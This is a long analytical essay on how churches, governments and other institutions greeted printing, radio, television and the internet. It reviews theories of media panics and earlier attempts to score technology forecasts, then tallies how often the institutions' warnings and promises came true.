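Officials warned of real effects more often than popular histories suggest. Children did find pornography online, uncensored networks weakened trust in governments, and people gathered with others who shared their views. But most of the warnings were about what people might read or see, while the better-documented harms came from how the new services worked. These services took advertising from newspapers and encouraged students to compare themselves with one another. The Decency Act would have put people in prison for frank talk about sex without addressing either problem.

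Those who welcomed the internet were right about trade and growth, which were large benefits, but they made a serious error about politics. Gore and his colleagues assumed that more information and more voices would by themselves improve democracy, and this made it easier to believe that governments should stand back. Orben cites a 1998 survey in which 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology was an autonomous force that nobody could stop. People who believe that have little reason to plan for failure. In the same 1996 act, Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the Supreme Court left that part in force.

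The overconfident promise about democracy seems the larger of the two errors, because leading governments made it about the whole medium and built policy on it, while courts or users soon defeated the worst of the American and Israeli restrictions. China's restrictions, however, lasted. It is harder to say what a more cautious government should have done in 1997. Facebook did not exist, hardly anyone had noticed Craigslist, and James Dewar of the RAND Corporation was about to argue from the history of printing that unintended consequences would dominate. A government that took every contemporary warning seriously would have had a long list of dangers that did not include anything about classified advertisements.

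## Why do institutions welcome some media and fear others?

Pius XI commissioned a radio station in February 1929 and warned parents about radio that December. Other institutions had equally mixed views of printing, television and the internet. Scholars have mostly tried to explain the fear. Their explanations affect how much weight an early warning deserves, because a warning based on observed harm is better evidence than one that comes from public anxiety or a threat to someone's income.

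### Moral panics and media panics

*Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) examines the outcry over scuffles between Mods and Rockers, two groups of English teenagers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. Cohen, a sociologist, called such an outcry a moral panic. In a moral panic, people come to see a person, group or event as a threat to society's values. The mass media describe it in stereotypes, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" denounce it, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities find some way of coping, and the problem then fades or gets worse.

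The media scholar Kirsten Drotner adapted this model to new media. Critcher's *Screen Savers* lists the five features of what Drotner calls a media panic. Older media start the debate and carry it. The tone is emotional, and people call the new medium either good or bad, with its opponents usually louder. The participants are adults, who mainly discuss children and teenagers. Many of them have a professional stake, for example as librarians, critics or academics. Finally, the debate develops like a story, often from a single case, through some public or professional intervention, to an apparent solution.

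Critcher tested both models on film and video games. British debate about film went on for decades and was too reasoned to count as a panic. In 1916 the Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, said chief constables blamed films for much of the recent rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. In the United States, the Catholic Legion of Decency threatened boycotts and helped force the studios to adopt a strict moral code, which lasted until the late 1960s. Hollywood's films played in both countries, so the medium alone can't explain the difference. The strength of the campaigners probably mattered more.

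A serious objection to both models is that the word "panic" implies that the reaction was excessive. Garland (2008) makes this point in *On the concept of moral panic* and adds that it is almost always an outsider's term. Anyone who applies it to an early warning must already know that the harm is small, which is what a forecaster is trying to find out. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated. Jenkins set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet, but he found far more of it than he had expected and ended up trying to raise public concern.

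Garland also noticed that specialists declined to call the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 a moral panic, although it met most of their criteria. He thinks they were unwilling to belittle people's grief and fear. If so, scholars' use of the label depends partly on how much they sympathise with the people who are afraid.

In an introduction written thirty years after the book, Cohen replied that calling something a moral panic doesn't mean the problem is imaginary. He also argued that researchers can often measure exaggeration. If newspapers say that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country, and the records show about 200 false claims a year, the newspapers are exaggerating. This only works for problems that someone already counts. Such records usually don't exist for a new medium, so scholars can identify a panic about it afterwards but seldom at the time.

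*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current concerns about AI may subside, as concerns about early portable cameras did. They may, but when a concern fades, that is only weak evidence that it was unfounded, because people can also get used to a real harm and stop complaining about it.

### Orben's cycle

Orben describes a four-stage cycle to explain why researchers keep failing to settle these worries. In the first stage, panic creation, people expect a new medium to be either very good or very bad, because they tend to believe that technology changes society and that they can do little to steer it. They also connect the medium with a trend that already troubles them, such as teenage violence.

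The next step is political outsourcing, in which politicians win credit for protecting children and standing up to companies but leave researchers to find the answers. Blaming a medium can also be easier than dealing with poverty or poor schools. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to children's maladjustment. His work helped bring about restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

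Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers have no shared theory of how media affect people, so they treat each medium as if nothing like it had existed before. They first ask whether it harms children in general, and only later ask which children it harms, which content is harmful, and whether troubled children seek the medium out. American film researchers were already making some of these distinctions in 1933, but researchers studying later media started again with the general question.

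In the last stage, the findings conflict with one another and arrive too late, when the medium is already part of everyday life. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that nobody can foresee a technology's harms when it is new, and that by the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Her example is the British plan to check the ages of visitors to pornographic sites. Because nearly everyone was already online, the plan would have required databases of very sensitive information. Eventually a newer technology attracts the public's attention, and the cycle begins again.

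The evidence on television and Facebook came late. The best test of whether early television harmed children's schooling came more than 50 years after the American licence freeze ended, and the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges came 18 years after the site opened. But the Facebook study used the same method as the television study, comparing places that got the medium at different times.

Orben criticises how governments and universities organise research, but she doesn't argue that the worries are false. She expects someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, if nobody has yet, and wants researchers to detect it sooner. She suggests a panel of experts could recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes. She also wants researchers to specify which use of a medium they examine, among whom, over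 what period, and how large the effect is.

### Threats to income and control

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) argues that economic and social interests often lie behind stated concerns about morals, health or safety. In The Conversation's interview *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people resist loss, not novelty, and that the loss may be of "income, identity, worldview or power". In his example of margarine, American dairy producers organised against the product, and its opponents used tax and labelling laws to keep it out of the market.

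*Change's Challengers*, a review of Juma's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists nine cases, including coffee, printing and genetically modified salmon. The review attributes printing's delay in the Ottoman Empire to Muslim cultural traditions, but historians have not established that cause. Juma's four kinds of loss are also very broad. Almost any objection could be described as defending a worldview, so the theory is hard to test except on losses of income and power.

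The same reasoning can explain why institutions welcome a medium that they can own or use for their own purposes. The Church printed indulgences, Brazil's generals favoured a friendly television network, and equipment makers sat on the group that urged Europe to build an information highway.

Juma also said that perceptions drive resistance, "not actual evidence". That goes too far, because people can be right about what they stand to lose, as Genoa's scribes were.

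### Responses to early harm

Officials may have seen something go wrong and responded sensibly. Leo X's bull of 1515 cited complaints and experience. If so, an official's opinion should also change when the evidence does. Samuel's change of mind about film may be an example.

But familiarity alone could have had the same effect on Samuel. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Complaints about the printing press came mostly in its early years, according to the same paper, although Adrien Baillet was still complaining about the number of books in 1685.

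Each explanation leads to different expectations about the record:

| Explanation | Who speaks | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or media panic | Moral leaders, older media, and professionals with a stake | Suddenly, often after a shocking case, and not for long | A threat to shared values, usually through the young |
| Orben's cycle | Worried adults, then politicians, then researchers | As the medium becomes popular, until a newer one appears | A social problem that already troubles the public |
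| Interests | Bodies that stand to lose or gain | When the medium starts to help them or their rivals | Harm to others, or benefits to others, that matches the speaker's own interest |
| Sound inference | Officials who receive complaints or evidence | After the first harms | Those particular harms |

### Welcome first, control later

The history of printing fits the interest explanation well. The Church used presses for more than twenty years before the first known controls. Cologne's government and the Archbishop of Mainz both acted after the appearance of books they objected to. The machine had changed little, but people the authorities could not direct were now using it.

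A panic explains the timing less well, because Cohen defines a panic as temporary and three popes issued similar orders over 28 years. Orben's cycle doesn't really apply, since the popes had no researchers to pass the problem to.

Institutions may have feared a medium because it threatened their interests or because they had reasonably concluded that it was harmful. The timing of their reactions fits both explanations equally well, because nobody can react to a dangerous book before someone prints it. We can test the explanations by looking at harms that an institution's own side caused, which an official simply watching for harm should also have noticed. The Church did not object to Heinrich Kramer's manual for witch trials, which carried a pope's words. German ministers who feared that politicians would abuse radio gave themselves a daily hour on it in 1932. These cases favour the interest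 explanation, although Kramer's readers mostly believed in witches and would not have counted the trials as a harm.

Later governments often moved to control a medium before rivals had used it. Germany's minister of home affairs called for regulation of radio in 1924, when hardly anyone had a set. Brazil's government subsidised television sets while it censored programmes. Part of the reason is that stations had to share wavelengths and so needed licences anyway. The American government welcomed the internet in 1993, then restricted it in 1996 because of pornography rather than a political rival. Welcome followed by control is therefore a clear pattern only for printing.

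Sometimes an institution competed with its rivals instead of restraining them. *Media, Childhood and the*, an encyclopedia entry on the history of these debates, says that cheap popular fiction alarmed British Evangelicals after the French Revolution. In response, they published religious tracts that looked like the fiction booklets and often gave them to poor children as prizes.

How tightly a medium is controlled is also a poor measure of how much it is feared. Critcher found that worry about video games was greatest in the United States, where the constitution's protection of free speech blocked most attempts to regulate them. Countries where worry was lower regulated games more easily because they already had boards that classified films.

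### Why content, and why the young?

Most official warnings were about what people would read, hear or watch, as one would expect if officials respond to visible harm. A censor can point to an offending page or scene, but no scene in a television comedy shows that voters are losing touch with local politics. Even officials who reasoned well from what they could see would have missed effects like that.

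According to the encyclopedia entry, people worried mainly about media's effect on the lower classes until the late nineteenth century, and then increasingly about its effect on the young. The early judgments of printing fit this account, since the Archbishop of Mainz feared for uneducated men and women who read German. Pius XII and the American Congress later feared for children. Orben notes that critics of a medium seldom think it might harm them.

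Critcher thinks that film alarmed teachers and clergy because it came between them and the children whose morals they were used to shaping. That would also explain why the ultra-Orthodox rabbis were so concerned about the next generation. But children have less experience than adults, so it is reasonable to check for harm to them first. Later evidence gives this approach mixed support, since in Italy some of television's largest effects were on the very young, but in Brazil some were on women over 35.

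### Different views within one church

A moral panic is supposed to mean broad agreement. Garland thinks such agreement has become rarer since the 1960s, as more people have gained access to the media. But two churchmen already disagreed about printing around 1470, and their interests explain the disagreement better than their religion does. Bishop Bussi praised the press and worked for printers. Archbishop Perotti proposed a censor and seems to have wanted the post himself.

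Institutional interests don't explain every such case. Ovadia Yosef did not sign the other rabbis' ban on the internet, apparently because he thought it could not work. The Vatican, which had once required approval for every book, opposed such censorship in 2002. Its officials may have come to value free expression or realized that they could no longer license anyone's writing.

### How much is an interested warning worth?

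A forecaster can put the effect of interest into numbers with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a warning is when the harm is real than when it is not:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose a harm has a 25 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 3. An institution with nothing at stake warns in 60 per cent of cases where such a harm is real and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. Its warning triples the odds, raising the chance to 50 per cent. An institution that would lose money warns in 90 per cent of the real cases and 75 per cent of the others. Its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance to about 29 per cent. Its silence would lower the chance to about 12 per cent, because it had a financial reason to warn. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any of the institutions that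 judged the four media.

Praise deserves the same skepticism. When the heads of electronics companies predict that a network will create jobs, they would probably say so whether or not it was true.

It also matters whether a warning is about harm to the people giving it or harm to others. In 1938, newspapers were losing advertising to radio, so they had a reason to exaggerate its danger to listeners, and they had no special knowledge of what listeners had done. Genoa's scribes had an equally strong motive to exaggerate, but they were asking for protection of their own trade, which they knew better than the city council did.

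## Have earlier attempts to score forecasts and warnings found a pattern?

Measuring how reliable institutions' warnings are requires a large set of old forecasts and a record of how each turned out. Researchers have assembled several such sets since the 1970s, covering the telephone, the internet, new inventions in general, and risks to health and the environment. These sets are more useful for showing which kinds of forecast succeed than for estimating how often institutions are right.

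### Forecasts of the telephone

In 1972 the US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. Some researchers tested whether anyone could predict such effects well by collecting what people had expected of an old technology and comparing that with what happened. They called the method retrospective technology assessment.

The best-known attempt is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, Pool and his students read official documents, technical publications, marketing literature, and speeches by business and government leaders.

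Some of the best forecasts came from people developing the telephone. In 1878, two months after the first commercial exchange opened, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors in London about a network in which a central office would connect any two homes or shops in a city. One of the worst forecasts, that the telephone would defeat crime, came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing.

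Bell had to think about what customers would pay for as well as what the wires could do, and his investors stood to lose money if he was wrong. But business experience did not guarantee foresight. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts that the president of Western Union turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876, and that British Post Office officials passed up the English patent. Both organisations ran telegraph networks and may have judged the telephone by the business they already had. Bell's letter is also famous partly because he succeeded, and failed inventors probably wrote equally confident letters that nobody kept.

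Pool warned that "aft-casts", or judgments about what a technology did, are "almost as hard as forecasts". Many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to become a broadcasting medium. In Budapest, a telephone newspaper that opened in 1893 offered news, share prices, concerts and lectures, and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio then made such services pointless, so someone scoring the forecast in 1950 would have called it a failure. By 2010, millions were watching films at home over telephone lines, so a scorer who set no deadline could call the same forecast a success.

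### Predictions about the internet

In 2001 Pew asked Elon University in North Carolina to apply Pool's method to the internet. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) was an early study. In 2003 a professor and 65 undergraduates compiled a much larger collection, Elon's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. It contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995.

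The collection has no success rate because its compilers thought it was too soon to judge most of the predictions. The sample is also unbalanced. The team at Elon University began with a list of 200 "Internet personalities", searched for their names, and recorded any prediction they found. They acknowledge that this gave too much space to people like Bill Gates, who had written a book of predictions. Institutions hardly appear in the collection. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists eight types of predictor, including entrepreneurs, journalists and legislators, but has no category for churches or professional bodies.

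Pew and Elon also surveyed experts between 2005 and 2011 about what life would be like in 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) looked back at eight of the topics and concluded that many forecasts were "on the mark". The review used no formal scoring rule, and the experts had volunteered, so they may not have been typical.

The experts were often almost evenly divided. Vogels and colleagues give percentages for seven of the topics, and in five of them the majority was between 51 and 57 per cent. The experts agreed most on two hopeful claims. In one survey, 81 per cent agreed that the internet would enhance human intelligence, and in another, 72 per cent expected it to make governments, businesses and other institutions much more efficient and responsive. Both claims are hard to score because people disagree about what intelligence is and how responsive institutions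 have become. The futurist Jamais Cascio, who had argued that the internet was making people smarter, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion.

The experts did better on language. Most rejected the idea that English would become so indispensable online that it displaced other languages. David Clark, an internet pioneer at MIT, had expected local languages to grow online. He later explained that a thousand entrepreneurs could translate a web page into Chinese more easily than a billion Chinese people could learn English. Like Bell, he had thought about what would be practical for ordinary users.

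### Forecasts of new inventions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

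Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and these trends continued. That is encouraging for anyone forecasting a new medium, but the forecasts were about inventions, not their effects on society. For example, Kahn and Wiener suggested that people might carry pocket telephones, but no one could have learned from this whether the phones would harm teenagers.

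In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how much it could trust its own predictions. He found several studies that had scored old forecasts, and commissioned another, but thought none of them revealed much.

Vague wording made some forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. In 1980 someone predicted that the world's population would grow by 55 per cent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It grew by about 50 per cent, to about 6.15 billion. The forecast was about 3 per cent too high for the total but a tenth too high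 for the growth, and a scorer has to decide which error matters.

Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Getting half of your predictions right is a good result if you gave each a 50 per cent chance, but a terrible one if you were 90 per cent sure. Muehlhauser also wanted to compare the forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, but the studies seldom allowed a fair comparison. Forecasters had little reason to be careful, because even the best-known long-range studies had apparently never gone back to check their own predictions.

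A reader in the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected that the question was too general for a yes or no answer. Albright's results support that objection, and so does later work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had asked experts for political forecasts up to 25 years ahead. He and his colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists had predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than other forecasters had, but were no better at predicting which borders would change. A success rate in one subject may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the forecasters are equally expert.

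### Were the false alarms really false?

Governments have a longer record of acting on warnings about health and the environment than on warnings about new media. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had described as a regulatory overreaction and concluded that only four were.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give scientists at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real. For that evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were no recent ones, they turned to national agencies and then to articles in scientific journals.

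About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. A federal research programme, for example, found that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir, though critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. In another third, the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and cases where critics had considered only one of several risks. Some involved a choice between two dangers. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. American regulators lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction.

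All four genuine false alarms were American. Officials planned to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and were slow to allow the irradiation of food. They also encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return.

Four out of 88 greatly understates the proportion of early warnings that were wrong, because the test favours the warnings. Acid rain counts as a real risk although most forests were not known to be suffering, so "partly borne out" would be fairer. Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases, but in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. That exclusion makes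 sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out a success, since health agencies looked at the evidence and kept recommending the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a handful of works by people who thought regulators were too cautious. These critics had every reason to choose their strongest examples, so the small number that passed the test is revealing.

Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their evidence can't establish this, because it compares one selected list with another. For an earlier volume in the same series, the editors deliberately chose only ignored warnings that had proved right. When they asked industry representatives for false alarms, they received no suitable examples.

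A false alarm can also be a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people, and no new strain had previously appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. The flu of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, so the break-even probability was:

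135 million ÷ 3.9 billion ≈ 3.5 per cent

If a vaccine would have prevented the whole cost of a similar epidemic, the money was well spent as long as the chance of such an epidemic was above 3.5 per cent. The true threshold was higher, since no programme reaches everyone and this one caused some deaths. But officials had good reason to think an epidemic was much more likely than that. Their worst mistake may have been to vaccinate immediately. One of their advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

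### A forecast of the internet from the history of printing

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, Dewar (1998) tried to predict the course of the internet from what happened after Gutenberg. He worked at RAND, an American research institute, but this was a personal paper based on four weeks' work, and he called it "speculation of the highest order".

Dewar argued that printing was the first true medium for one person to reach many, and that networked computers were the first for many people to reach many others. He thought no medium in between, including radio and television, had brought as great a change. He listed ways in which networks were starting to alter how people stored, found, owned and acquired knowledge, as printing had. He relied for the consequences of printing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who argued that it had helped to cause the Reformation and the Scientific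 Revolution. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible and Copernicus to correct an ancient work of astronomy, but both helped to overturn the systems they had set out to repair.

From this history, Dewar concluded that the internet's effects would be profound, slow to appear and mostly unintended. He recommended regulating it as little as possible and trying out policies on a small scale, while watching for surprises. His main claims can now be scored:

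| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2010, on a deliberately cautious estimate, about 50 per cent of American households will have a computer and 30 per cent an internet connection | A Census Bureau survey that year found about 77 and 71 per cent | Borne out as a minimum |
| It will take decades to see the full effects | In 2024 economists were still working out what a website from 1995 had done to newspapers | Borne out so far |
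| Copyright will not work on computer networks | Piracy sharply reduced music sales, but paid streaming later recovered much of the loss, and courts still enforce copyright | Partly borne out |
| Countries that regulate least will gain most (implied by his advice) | The United States, with light rules, has the largest internet companies, but China, with some of the strictest, comes second | Partly borne out |
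| Unintended consequences will dominate | Some were important, but online trade and economic growth were intended | Untestable, because "dominate" has no measure |
| The changes will be as dramatic as those that followed printing | Nobody has a common scale for the two | Untestable |

The history of printing gave Dewar good reason to expect large and surprising changes, but he couldn't work out from it what they would be. He projected his figures for households from the shares that already had a computer (28 per cent) or a connection (11 per cent), not from the history of printing. He may have come closest to a specific success when he described an "Internet book" that a large group of people would write and constantly update. Wikipedia opened three years later. Dewar gets no formal credit because he had said that such parallels were not predictions. He also got the idea largely by watching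 internet users, who were already writing shared lists of answers to common questions.

His advice on regulation had weaker support. He wrote that societies that restricted printing fell behind, but several of his examples have nothing to do with restriction. He blamed China's slow progress on its thousands of characters and watery ink, and Korea's on scholars who ignored a new alphabet. He also wrote that Islamic empires had suppressed the press until the nineteenth century, a claim historians have since questioned. Catholic censorship of astronomy was a better example, but it doesn't follow that a country should avoid every kind of rule.

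Dewar also had little historical evidence to draw on when he considered the internet's harms, because Eisenstein had barely discussed those of printing. A colleague gave him a list of abuses already common online. People were sending viruses, starting quarrels for fun, and publishing the addresses of people who had annoyed them so that strangers would harass them. An automated account replied to any mention of Turkey or Armenia with false claims about the Armenian genocide. These problems later became serious public concerns, but Dewar mentioned them only in a section of afterthoughts. He suggested studying how earlier societies had dealt with the harms of printing. If he had done this before giving his advice, he would have had to weigh Kramer's manual for witch trials against the gains in science.

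### A rate for individuals, but not for institutions

People have forecast a technology's capabilities and cost more successfully than its effects on society. Kahn and Wiener did well on computers, and even Dewar's cautious figures were in the right direction. Forecasts of social effects were often too vague to score, and many of the important effects were ones nobody had forecast. This seriously limits how well we can judge churches and governments, because they mostly spoke about beliefs, morals and public order.

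Albright's 80 per cent is the clearest success rate for forecasts about communication, but it covers only a list of inventions that two futurists predicted. Applying it to a pope's warning about heresy or a president's promise about democracy would be a mistake.

Hansen and Tickner come closest to an error rate for institutions because they studied government actions. But to calculate one, they would need to know how many risks governments had acted on, including those nobody complained about. Suppose the number was 400. The four genuine false alarms would mean an error rate of 1 per cent if critics had noticed every mistake, and 10 per cent if they had missed another 36. A researcher could measure the rate for one regulator by checking everything it restricted over a fixed period against later evidence.

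## What base rate do the four cases give?

No collection of old forecasts gives a success rate for churches, governments and professional bodies, so a forecaster has to work one out from their early judgments of the four media. Those judgments contain 41 claims, 28 of which can be tested against the evidence. About half of the 28 came true in full, and most of the others came true in part. Warnings were about as accurate as promises. But the figures change a good deal with the scoring rules, and four media are too few to estimate any of them precisely.

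### The verdicts in one table

The table lists each claim as a harm or a benefit according to the institution's own view. Two verdicts hold only on the narrow reading given in brackets.

| Medium | Institution and year | Stance | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Venice's council, 1469 | Embrace | Benefit: cheap and plentiful books | Borne out |
| Press | Archbishop of Mainz, 1485; Leo X, 1515 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: more learning | Borne out |
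| Press | Prince-Bishop of Würzburg, 1479 | Embrace | Benefit: correct and uniform service books | Partly borne out |
| Press | Leo X, 1515 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: help in converting unbelievers | Untestable |
| Press | Genoa's scribes and illuminators, 1472 | Alarm | Harm: less work for scribes | Borne out |
| Press | Alexander VI, 1501; Leo X, 1515 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: the spread of heresy | Borne out |
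| Press | Archbishop of Mainz, 1485 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: corrupted Scripture and misled readers | Untestable |
| Radio | Pope Pius XI, 1931 | Embrace | Benefit: preaching that reaches all peoples | Borne out |
| Radio | Pope Pius XI, 1931 | Embrace | Benefit: converts | Untestable |
| Radio | Germany's minister of home affairs, 1924 | Alarm | Harm: abusive political influence | Borne out |
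| Radio | League of Nations, 1936 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: listeners turned against other nations | Partly borne out |
| Radio | Sykes committee, 1923 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: heavy advertising makes radio unpopular | Not borne out |
| Radio | Sykes committee, 1923 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: advertising lowers the standard of programmes | Untestable |
| Radio | Pope Pius XI, 1929 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: moral and religious ruin of the young | Untestable |
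| Television | Pius XII, 1954 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: family recreation back in the home | Borne out |
| Television | Norway's parliament, by 1960 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: a state service without stupefying effects | Borne out (on turnout) |
| Television | Pius XII, 1954 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: help for education | Partly borne out |
| Television | Second Vatican Council, 1963 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: news that helps citizens serve the common good | Partly borne out |
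| Television | Pius XII, 1957 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: stronger family bonds | Untestable |
| Television | Brazil's military government, from 1964 | Embrace | Benefit: national integration | Untestable |
| Television | Pius XII, 1954 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: materialism and hedonism in the home | Borne out |
| Television | Pius XII, 1954 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: the young imitate what they see | Partly borne out |
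| Television | American Media Task Force, late 1960s | Alarm | Harm: a more violent society | Untestable |
| Internet | US government, 1993–94 | Embrace | Benefit: economic growth | Borne out |
| Internet | European Commission, 1994 | Embrace | Benefit: large numbers of new jobs | Borne out |
| Internet | White House, 1997 | Embrace | Benefit: online trade worth tens of billions of dollars by 2000 | Borne out |
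| Internet | US government, 1993 | Embrace | Benefit: the best schools and teachers available to every student | Borne out (on access) |
| Internet | US government, 1993 | Embrace | Benefit: work from almost anywhere | Partly borne out |
| Internet | US government, 1994 | Embrace | Benefit: citizens take a greater part in decisions | Partly borne out |
| Internet | US Supreme Court, 1997 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: parents soon have an effective way to block sexual material | Partly borne out |
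| Internet | US government, 1994 | Embrace | Benefit: stronger democracies | Not borne out |
| Internet | White House, 1997 | Embrace | Benefit: online trade reaches its full potential only without regulation | Untestable |
| Internet | Bangemann group, 1994 | Embrace | Benefit: countries that act quickly avoid a collapse in investment | Untestable |
| Internet | Singapore's regulator, 1996 | Conditional acceptance | Benefit: regulation helps to make the country an information hub | Untestable |
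| Internet | China's Ministry of Public Security, 1997 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: a weaker hold of the state on its citizens | Borne out |
| Internet | US Congress, 1996 | Alarm | Harm: children encounter pornography | Borne out |
| Internet | Bangemann group, 1994 | Embrace | Harm: a two-tier society | Partly borne out |
| Internet | Vatican communications council, 2002 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: mutually suspicious groups | Partly borne out |
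| Internet | US government in court, 1997 | Alarm | Harm: indecent material drives users away | Not borne out |
| Internet | Vatican communications council, 2002 | Conditional acceptance | Harm: long immersion damages some people | Untestable |
| Internet | Ultra-Orthodox rabbis, 2000 | Alarm | Harm: danger to the continuation of the generations | Untestable |

That makes 15 claims borne out, 10 partly borne out, 3 not borne out and 13 untestable. Cheap books and more learning could have been counted as one claim, but they have separate rows because different institutions spoke of them. Separating them adds one success to the total.

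### Strict and lenient counts

A strict scorer counts only claims that came true in full, and treats the two narrow readings as partial successes. A lenient scorer also counts partial successes. Both exclude the untestable claims.

| Count | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Media that drew alarm from some institution | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Testable claims by alarmed institutions that came true | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
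| All testable warnings that came true | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Testable promises that came true | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Major effects that no institution named | 4 | 10 |
| Remedies that worked | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Whether institutions usually greet a new medium with alarm depends almost entirely on what counts as alarm. All four media caused alarm if the term covers a petition against certain printed books or a call for regulation. Only the internet did if an institution has to tell people to do without the medium, and even the rabbis who banned it from homes made an exception for work.

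On the strict count, 50 per cent of warnings and 44 per cent of promises were counted as correct. On the lenient count, the rates were 83 and 94 per cent. The choice of count affects the rates far more than whether the claims are warnings or promises, so the results give no reason to trust either kind of claim more. Alarmed institutions did well, but only four of their claims were testable. If untestable claims counted as failures, the strict rates would fall to 33 per cent for warnings and 30 per cent for promises.

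Single verdicts also matter, because each is worth about 8 percentage points among the warnings and 6 among the promises. Würzburg's service books could be scored as a full success, since Kawohl notes that the bishop's printer used such good type that the diocese did not need to reprint his liturgical books in the sixteenth century. Pius XI's hope of reaching all peoples could be marked down. Aleteia's *Vatican Radio celebrates 95th anniversary* (2026) reports that the station now broadcasts to every continent, but some governments kept it from their citizens. Depending on how these two cases are scored, the strict rate for promises could be anywhere from 38 to 50 per cent.

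The choice of deadline can matter more. Dittmar and Seabold, in an article for the LSE, report that book prices fell by an average of 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. At that rate, a book would cost 11 per cent less after five years, 70 per cent less after fifty and 91 per cent less after a hundred. A scorer with a short deadline might have called Venice's claim about cheap books a disappointment.

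The lenient rates probably make the claims look more accurate than they were, because few claims are precise enough to be proved wrong. Scientists who assess health risks also find it hard to rule out an effect. Hansen and Tickner, who scored alleged false alarms, point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before it calls a substance "probably not carcinogenic to humans", and had put only one substance in that class. Hansen and Tickner left about a third of their own cases undecided, which is close to the share of claims here that can't be tested.

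### Effects nobody named and remedies that failed

The lenient list of unnamed effects has ten entries. Printing helped cities grow and witch trials spread. Radio led ordinary Germans to denounce their Jewish neighbours. Television lowered voter turnout in the United States, reduced births in Brazil, led people to retire earlier and made American representatives less extreme. Light entertainment on television also helped a populist party in Italy. The internet drew away the advertising that had paid for local newspapers' political reporting, and an early social network harmed students' mental health.

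A strict scorer would keep only city growth, American turnout, Brazilian births and the loss of newspaper advertising. The others are smaller, less certain or covered by a vague official warning. For example, the German minister's fear of political influence could cover the denunciations. Neither total has a natural denominator, because nobody has a complete list of television's effects. Researchers also look for effects surprising enough to publish, which makes unforeseen ones easier to find.

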